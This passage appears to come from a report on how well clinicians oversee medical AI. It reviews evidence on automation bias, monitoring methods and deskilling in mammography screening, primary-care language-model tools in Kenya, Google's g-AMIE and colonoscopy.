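In two later experiments, each radiologist read the same images with and without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS screening programme on 60 cases, using a commercial product and errors it had actually made. For the 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations on these images with AI (0.44 per second, compared with 0.47 unaided).

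False alarms had the opposite effect. For 14 cancer-free cases that the software had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. This may be because each mark comes with a score, and a low score can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal image with three marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled this case unaided, but only two did with the AI. However, the AI round always came second, six weeks after the first, and no comparison group read twice without AI. If readers had become less inclined to recall anyone, both results would have moved in the directions observed.

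AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the other experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations with AI ratings, 30% of which the investigators had shifted by one category. When readers saw the AI's advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they gave their own verdict first, they switched to the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%). In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends reading the images before opening the AI output as the easiest protection against anchoring on its answer. The experiment gives that recommendation little support, although the two counts measure slightly different things. Both rates roughly halved when heatmaps showed which areas had influenced the software, but readers did that part last and may have improved with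 practice.

These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice changes what radiologists conclude, even experienced ones. A regulator can't use them to estimate how often this happens in a clinic. The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the German-led and Milan experiments, and in 47% of those in the NHS one. If six women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer and the software misses one in ten of those cancers, a radiologist would see such a miss about once in 1,700 mammograms. In the test by Taib and colleagues, nearly one case in four was a missed cancer.

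It isn't clear whether this makes the catch rates in these studies higher or lower than they would be in practice. Readers who see frequent errors can learn to distrust the software, so they may do better in the laboratory than in a clinic, where the software is nearly always right. The Boston radiologists described earlier also missed more cancers when cancers were rare. On the other hand, no patient depends on a laboratory reading, and no colleague reads the images afterwards.

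### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared two entire screening workflows. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without the software's marks and then again with them. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers told readers to recall the women flagged unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups and rolled a die before each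 session to decide which group's to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found, the recalls and the workload. The results for interval cancers took longer. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one was due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

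| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just within that limit. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, despite the phrase "fewer missed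 cancer cases" in Lund University's headline.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screens. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Detecting cancers that would never have surfaced is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment and also raises measured sensitivity. The additional cancers included 23 in situ (cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue). About half of these were high-grade and none were low-grade, which is somewhat reassuring. Later screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers were found early rather than overdiagnosed.

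All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Non-randomised comparisons elsewhere found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a German study of 463,094 women in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were slightly lower with AI. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and recalls fell by about a fifth.

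### Why a good team result is not a catch rate

A screening service can improve while its radiologists become worse at catching the software's errors. Suppose the software misses one cancer in ten, and seeing no warning lowers readers' detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the NHS experiment. This alone would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, but a 3.6-point rise in detection of the other nine-tenths, thanks to the software's help, would offset it.

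Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false positive rate that access to the AI had not introduced harmful automation bias. But that rate measures only false alarms, so it can't show whether low scores reassured readers who would otherwise have seen a tumour. Readers in the NHS experiment did badly in that situation. MASAI was also designed so that the scores would influence readers. The researchers expected them to recall fewer women without cancer when the score was low, and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. An inspector who treated every sign of reliance on the score as a failure of oversight would therefore be faulting readers for using it as the trial intended.

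The trial does provide some evidence that readers rejected bad advice. Among the first 80,033 women, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Readers recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301. Recalling those 301 as well would have increased recalls in the AI group by 35%, from 861 to 1,162. If none of the 301 had cancer, the software raised 354 false alarms, including the 53 women recalled without cancer, and readers rejected 85% of them. But some of the 301 may have had a cancer that the software correctly marked, like the 13 cancers that second readers dismissed in the cancer-enriched cohort mentioned earlier.

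Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with low scores (1 to 7). To calculate a catch rate, researchers would also need to know how many low-scoring cancers the radiologists missed, and how many of those were visible at the time. In earlier studies, 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If the same share applied to the 82 interval cancers in the AI group, radiologists would have missed 16 to 25 visible cancers, some of which the software had probably flagged. Even a trial of this size has too few errors to estimate a catch rate precisely.

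A comparison with the control group would tell us more. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during screening, but they planned to store the trial's images for reanalysis. They could now score the control images, identify the low-scoring cancers in both groups, and check whether two radiologists without AI found a larger share of them than readers who saw the low score. Any difference would reflect both the effect of the score and the effect of using one reader instead of two, but screening services have to judge the same trade-off.

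A regulator may still reasonably prefer the trial to a catch rate. The trial's results reflect errors at the rate they occur in practice, including those that a second reader or consensus meeting corrects. The trial also compares these results with those of the care women would otherwise have received. A service with a 40% catch rate and very few AI errors may be safer than one with a 90% catch rate and many errors. For judging whether women are better off, MASAI provides far more direct evidence than an experiment with 12 wrong suggestions.

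The trial doesn't establish how much of the benefit depends on the radiologist, because no group was screened with AI alone. It also doesn't guarantee that the benefit will last. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time. I think the same caution applies to a new software version or a less experienced team. The trial provides a baseline for them, but somebody still has to check that they meet it.

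### Why one site has to wait years

In a service that screens 20,000 women a year, about 35 of them would have an interval cancer at the rate in MASAI's control group, and chance alone could move that number between about 24 and 47. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in the rate, the service would need about 45,000 women before the change and 45,000 after it. Screening the second group would take more than two years, and the last women screened would then need two years of follow-up. If radiologists became complacent in January 2027, the service might not be able to demonstrate the harm until spring 2031.

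If ten such services pooled their data, they would screen 45,000 women in under three months but would still have to wait two years for the interval cancers. The pooled figures could also hide one bad site among nine good ones.

The number of cancers found at screening provides a faster signal, since the same service would expect 100 or more a year. But that number also depends on who comes for screening, and overdiagnosis can raise it. The recall rate provides a signal sooner still, and MASAI's researchers monitored it throughout because a fall below its earlier level could have meant that readers were missing cancers.

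### What a radiology department can monitor

In March 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists published final guidance for departments in Britain, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, after consulting on a draft the previous summer. The College advises departments to audit AI outputs against pathology or patient outcomes where possible, track how often the AI's findings differ from the radiologist's, and discuss AI errors at the regular meetings where radiologists learn from mistakes. Departments set their own sample sizes and thresholds for action.

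The draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, asked whether radiologists were using AI appropriately, "neither over relying on nor disregarding it". The final version asks only whether all users are using the AI as clinically intended. This wording is weaker because a department could answer yes without checking for over-reliance.

The guidance illustrates disagreement monitoring with software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. If disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department might review the cases and monitor more closely. Over-reliance would lower the rate instead, so the department also needs to investigate when the rate falls below a set level. Otherwise it would miss radiologists who had begun to accept everything the software reports.

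The example audit classes a result as correct when the AI and the radiologist's report agree, and sends only discrepancies for expert review. This works tolerably in shadow running, but in live use it counts errors that the radiologist accepts as successes, just as treating the signed record as the right answer does. The College accepts that full expert review may be unnecessary for detecting change, provided that the method stays the same. But if reliance on the AI is growing, the same method will miss more errors each time, and the software will appear to improve. Experts should therefore also re-read a random sample of the cases where the AI and the report agree.

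In breast screening, disagreement between radiologists and the software is more useful to monitor when cases the radiologist recalls despite a low score are counted separately from cases the radiologist clears despite a high one. In MASAI's safety analysis, radiologists recalled 440 of the 36,815 women whom the software scored 1 to 9, or 1.2%. A similar service screening 20,000 women a year would expect about 55 such recalls each quarter, so it could notice within months if the number halved. The fall might mean fewer needless recalls or less attention to low-scoring images. A planted-error test using cancers that the software scores low could help show which explanation is right.

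Changes in equipment can distort all these figures. The College describes a screening product whose recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all examinations, after a routine upgrade to the mammography system. Radiologists' disagreement with the software would have risen sharply even if their own reading had not changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's screening AI also needed new thresholds when researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. Departments therefore need to record software versions alongside disagreement rates and restart the comparison after an upgrade.

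Discrepancy meetings can add detail that rates lack if the department has kept the AI score and marks that the radiologist saw. For each interval cancer, reviewers can check whether the software marked the tumour and the reader dismissed it, both missed something visible, or nothing was visible. They should judge visibility before they see the AI's output, with normal images mixed in to limit hindsight bias.

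Comparisons between individual readers need more caution. At MASAI's rates, a radiologist doing 5,000 readings a year would see about 100 extra-high-risk flags. If readers typically recall 40% of these women, one reader's annual figure could differ from that by nine or ten percentage points by chance. A much larger gap is a good reason to look at that reader's cases. Differences between sites are easier to detect because the numbers are larger. The College keeps a registry where departments can find others using the same product.

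## Primary care: clinicians supervising language models

Primary care covers every kind of illness, so an evaluator can't judge its software by a single finding, such as a tumour on a mammogram. Large language models can comment on almost any consultation, and developers have given clinicians different roles in working with them. At a chain of clinics in Kenya, the model checks the clinician's decisions. In an experiment by Google, the model interviewed the patient and a physician checked its work. In a trial in Pakistan, physicians could consult a chatbot, and investigators had deliberately put errors in some of its advice.

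### AI Consult: a model that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, and who diagnoses and prescribes independently. Penda's AI Consult works inside the electronic record. When the clinical officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. The model returns a suggested action, a written reason (which may not reflect what actually produced the result) and a colour:

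- green: no concerns, shown as a tick
- yellow: moderate concerns, shown as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
- red: a safety-critical concern, shown as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

The clinician can then leave the record as it is or change it, which triggers another check.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool at 15 of the clinics. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the work. Penda randomly assigned 57 clinicians to work with AI Consult and 49 to work without it. The analysis included 39,579 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025 (the abstract gives 39,849). For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded its alerts but did not show them.

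Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main study period, from March, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29.0% of visits with the tool and 34.5% without it, and treatment errors in about 49.5% and 56.7%.

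The raters saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group, so part of the improvement may reflect longer notes rather than better care. The raters also often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors.

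### What an unresolved red alert means

Penda's main measure of clinicians' response was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was red. At first the rate was 35–40% both in the group that saw the alerts and in the group that didn't, so showing them had made almost no difference.

Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed staff at each clinic to promote it, and coached clinicians individually. It also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

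Part of that fall came from clinicians making fewer decisions that triggered a red alert. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Comparing the first and last checks suggests that clinicians cleared roughly 11% to 22% of red visits at the start and about 43% at the end.

A red alert left unresolved may mean that the clinician ignored it or never saw it. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

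A clinician who leaves an alert red may also have good reason to disagree with it. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medication down. An earlier version of AI Consult treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. A clinician who gives unnecessary treatment to clear such an alert lowers the left-in-red rate but makes care worse.

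The physicians' ratings show that the unresolved alerts were mixed. For each category, the table gives the share of visits with an error, grouped by the colour of the last check.

| Last check | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative, but raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis. They also found a treatment error in a third of the visits left in green for treatment. The left-in-red rate misses those errors because the software hadn't flagged them and the clinician hadn't noticed them. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever colour the last check showed.

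Like the override rate, the left-in-red rate therefore doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Using it to rank staff adds another problem, because clinicians can improve their position by complying with every alert. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with AI Consult were leaving no visits in red, and these may have been either the best clinicians at Penda or the most compliant.

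Experts can distinguish between these possibilities by reviewing a sample of alerts. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan family physicians review 1,000 red alerts from an almost identical version of the tool. The panel judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

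The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. A log that records only whether clinicians ignored an alert would not capture these cases. The figure of 716 may be too high, because the panel had to read the software's advice to judge the response, and persuasive advice could have made a reasonable refusal look careless.

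The 42 bad alerts are too few to show how well clinicians reject bad advice. At the same rate of bad alerts, an auditor who needs 93 of them would have to review about 2,200 red alerts.

### When the advice was harmful

Agweyu's team also studied the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that the software had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48.

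The catch rate is 42% (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%) if only complete rejection counts as a catch, and 78% if partial adoption also counts. A regulator would need to choose a definition before collecting data. Very few studies provide a catch rate from ordinary work with real patients, as this one does.

Clinicians in the study also acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. That comparison probably exaggerates how readily they accepted bad advice. In a later audit of the 37 recommendations rated as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. Clinicians were counted as acting on such advice if they left their plan unchanged, whereas acting on beneficial advice meant changing it.

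In 362 consultations, the software gave helpful guidance but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan. These cases are not automation bias, but they matter here because Penda installed the software to catch such mistakes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the software's harmful recommendations.

### Whether patients did better

In the study by Korom and colleagues, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group reported by telephone eight days later that they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain the difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

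The 2026 trial was a stronger test. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

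After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment can reverse the direction because the clinics contributed different proportions of patients to the two groups. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group, while another contributed 401 and 1,088. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

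Individual cases can be more impressive than these averages. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting the referral that led to a heart defect diagnosis. But 60% of the patients in the trial had fevers or infections, and most people in both groups recovered. The investigators cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, so a regulator can't expect a clinic network to monitor oversight by comparing rates of those events.

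### Guardrailed AMIE: a physician edits the model's work

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that holds diagnostic conversations with patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version called g-AMIE, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It asks the patient questions by text but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment during the conversation. Afterwards it drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note that includes a diagnosis and a plan. A physician reads the drafts alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

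Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scripted scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers worked under the same restrictions as g-AMIE and wrote the same documents. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had produced them. A separate panel of physicians rated the drafts before and after editing.

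g-AMIE's drafts were the best of the three. In an automated comparison with the scripted answers, its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. But the reviewing physicians' edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of scenarios:

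| Who drafted the note | Edits improved diagnostic quality | Edits did not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 4 | 56 (including 13 made worse) |
| Early-career physicians | 12 | 48 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 10 | 50 |

A split of 13 worse to 4 better would arise by chance only about one time in 20 if edits were equally likely to help or harm. Edits to g-AMIE's treatment plans had a more mixed effect, tending to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests.

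Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The reviewers and the raters may have disagreed on medical questions, or about whether a note should mainly serve the patient, the next clinician or the billing department. Many edits removed invented details or added warnings and urgent referrals, and the rating scales captured these changes poorly. The reviewers had no training in the task and few ways to act on their doubts. g-AMIE's notes were also long, and reviewers found checking them hard work.

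The paper also mentions regression towards the mean, which I find the most convincing explanation for the contrast between g-AMIE and the human interviewers. When a draft is already good, a differing second opinion is more likely to lower its rating than to raise it. The leading diagnosis was correct in about four scenarios out of five, so reviewers had only about 11 wrong ones to correct. In the same way, review adds errors when the software is accurate and false overrides outnumber catches.

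In a qualitative review of the edits, Vedadi and colleagues found that the physicians consistently corrected invented details, so the experiment isn't evidence that physicians are unable to catch AMIE's mistakes. A regulator can still learn little from their approvals, though. The physicians accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, yet the independent raters thought the physicians had failed to edit it appropriately in 43.3%.

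The scenarios were artificial, the conversations were text-only, and all the researchers worked for Google's parent company. The reviewers might also have had more reason to intervene with real patients, since a physician who doubts a note can usually call the patient.

### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of whether training protects physicians from a chatbot's mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the investigators planted clinically significant errors in some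 of the other group's suggestions.

Patel, in the newsletter AI-Rx, reports that three of the six cases contained planted errors and that diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3% in the group that received the errors and 84.9% in the other group, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. Patel also gives a reduction of 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment. The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18.3 points lower with the errors. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the raw gap across all six means a loss of about 23 points in the three cases that contained them.

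The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so that loss combines the harm of bad advice with the lack of good advice. Not all of it is automation bias, since a physician who ignored every suggestion would probably also have scored lower. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* in the AEA RCT Registry, describes two groups, both of which receive the model's recommendations. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from physicians abandoning answers they would otherwise have got right.

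The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. But 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot did not prevent a substantial loss. Regulators should therefore be wary when a manufacturer's only evidence of effective oversight is staff training.

A larger follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), randomised 72 physicians trained in AI to assess six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. It tests a change to what physicians see on the screen, which Veeva's listing of the trial describes as information about the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The confidence signal can only help if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

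### Matching the measure to the clinician's role

For software that raises alerts, like AI Consult, a regulator could ask the manufacturer for the left-in-red rate over time, with a shadow-mode group to show what clinicians do when they see no alerts. The manufacturer should also have experts assess a random sample of visits, including green ones, before seeing the software's advice. If the left-in-red rate falls and the experts find fewer errors, the alerts are probably helping, but if errors don't fall too, clinicians may be changing their notes only to clear the alerts.

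When a clinician edits a draft, as with g-AMIE, experts can rate the versions from before and after review without knowing which is which. Comparing the ratings measures the net effect of review, including any harm from false overrides. Planting errors in some drafts would show whether reviewers are missing mistakes or have few to find.

To test whether clinicians catch a specific dangerous mistake that may occur once in thousands of consultations, a regulator would need a study with planted errors, like the one in Pakistan, though its scores may not hold in a clinic.

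Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-5.1 with stronger models, so the error rates in these studies are out of date. The results for clinicians may not apply to the newer models either, since people may check a more accurate model less and find its remaining mistakes harder to spot. Penda built AI Consult to make switching models easy, which is a good reason to repeat the measurements after each switch. Kenya's device regulator does not require this because it decided that the product was outside its remit.

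## Colonoscopy: whether skill declines when AI is always on

Clinicians are unlikely to catch a software error that they could not recognise on their own. If regular use of AI weakens their unaided ability, an effect researchers call deskilling, oversight can get worse even if the software and the review procedure stay the same. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where, even before AI arrived, many clinics tracked how often doctors found precancerous growths.

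In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera, in order to find and remove polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp, and sometimes plays a sound. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a real polyp, and must also look for polyps that the software has not marked. The endoscopist's technique matters even when the software works well, because the software can't mark a polyp that is hidden behind a fold and never appears on camera.

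The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. But the rate doesn't reflect the size of the adenomas or whether a patient had one or five. It also doesn't show what share of patients with adenomas the endoscopist identified, because nobody knows how many had adenomas that were missed.

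### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. The centres installed detection software in November and December 2021. It then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

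The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the AI software was installed and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while staff got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
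|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The rate fell at all four centres. After adjustment for patients' age group, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

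Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI. The automatic switching also supports their reading, because endoscopists could not choose which patients to examine without AI. So does the fact that the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

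### Other explanations for the fall

The switching did not randomise the before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to see diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time.

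However, those figures exclude the screening colonoscopies that the centres had stopped doing, so total workload may have risen much less. Some evidence also counts against tiredness as an explanation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* found that, in a Montreal hospital, the detection rate without AI was 39.4% in endoscopists' first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones.

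A change in the patients is harder to rule out. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older. The reason for referral was unknown for 35% of patients before installation and 40% after.

The size of the fall also varied between centres. Based on the published counts, detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another, but only from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the other two. Detection fell most at the centres where it started highest, which could be regression towards the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

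Detection was also lower than expected on the days with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. The rate on AI days was 25.3%. Chance could explain why this was below the original rate, but something may have reduced detection both with and without AI. A change in patients would do that, and so would deskilling if the software made up for only part of the loss. A comparison centre with no AI during the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

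Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter published under the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a change "skill reallocation". With reliable prompts, endoscopists may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining. They distinguish this gradual change from automation bias. A lost skill and a changed habit would affect a patient examined on a day without AI equally, but a hospital could probably reverse a habit more easily.

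Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents that the study was hypothesis-generating, and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for a decline in unaided detection and found none.

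*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards.

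These results do not rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points from the first phase to the last. That group also found no more polyps with AI than without it, perhaps because its members paid little attention to the software. If so, removing it would have affected them little. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

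The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the software is removed. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI, but less so for one whose software fails suddenly, since its endoscopists would have no time to readjust.

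The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years. In colonoscopies performed without AI, endoscopists who had started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. But the study was not randomised, and ordinary learning over three years could have offset some loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also attributes the Polish fall mainly to less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because that study had none.

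A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), uses the Japanese data to propose that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial polyps. Endoscopists found larger adenomas more often without AI, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high among patients examined without it. But matching can't remove differences that the researchers didn't record, so these patients may simply have had more cancer.

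### What a loss of skill would mean for oversight

If endoscopists search less carefully on their own, they will probably find fewer of the polyps that the software misses. Suppose the software fails to mark 100 of 1,000 adenomas, and the endoscopist finds 60 of those 100. If the endoscopist's 60 fell by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the Polish detection rate, it would drop to 48. The number of adenomas missed by both would rise from 40 to 52, although the software had not changed.

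These figures are invented. Budzyń and colleagues did not test the point directly, because they measured unaided detection with the software off and did not report how many unmarked adenomas endoscopists found with it on. Endoscopists might search for unmarked polyps just as carefully when the software is on, or even less carefully because they expect it to find everything.

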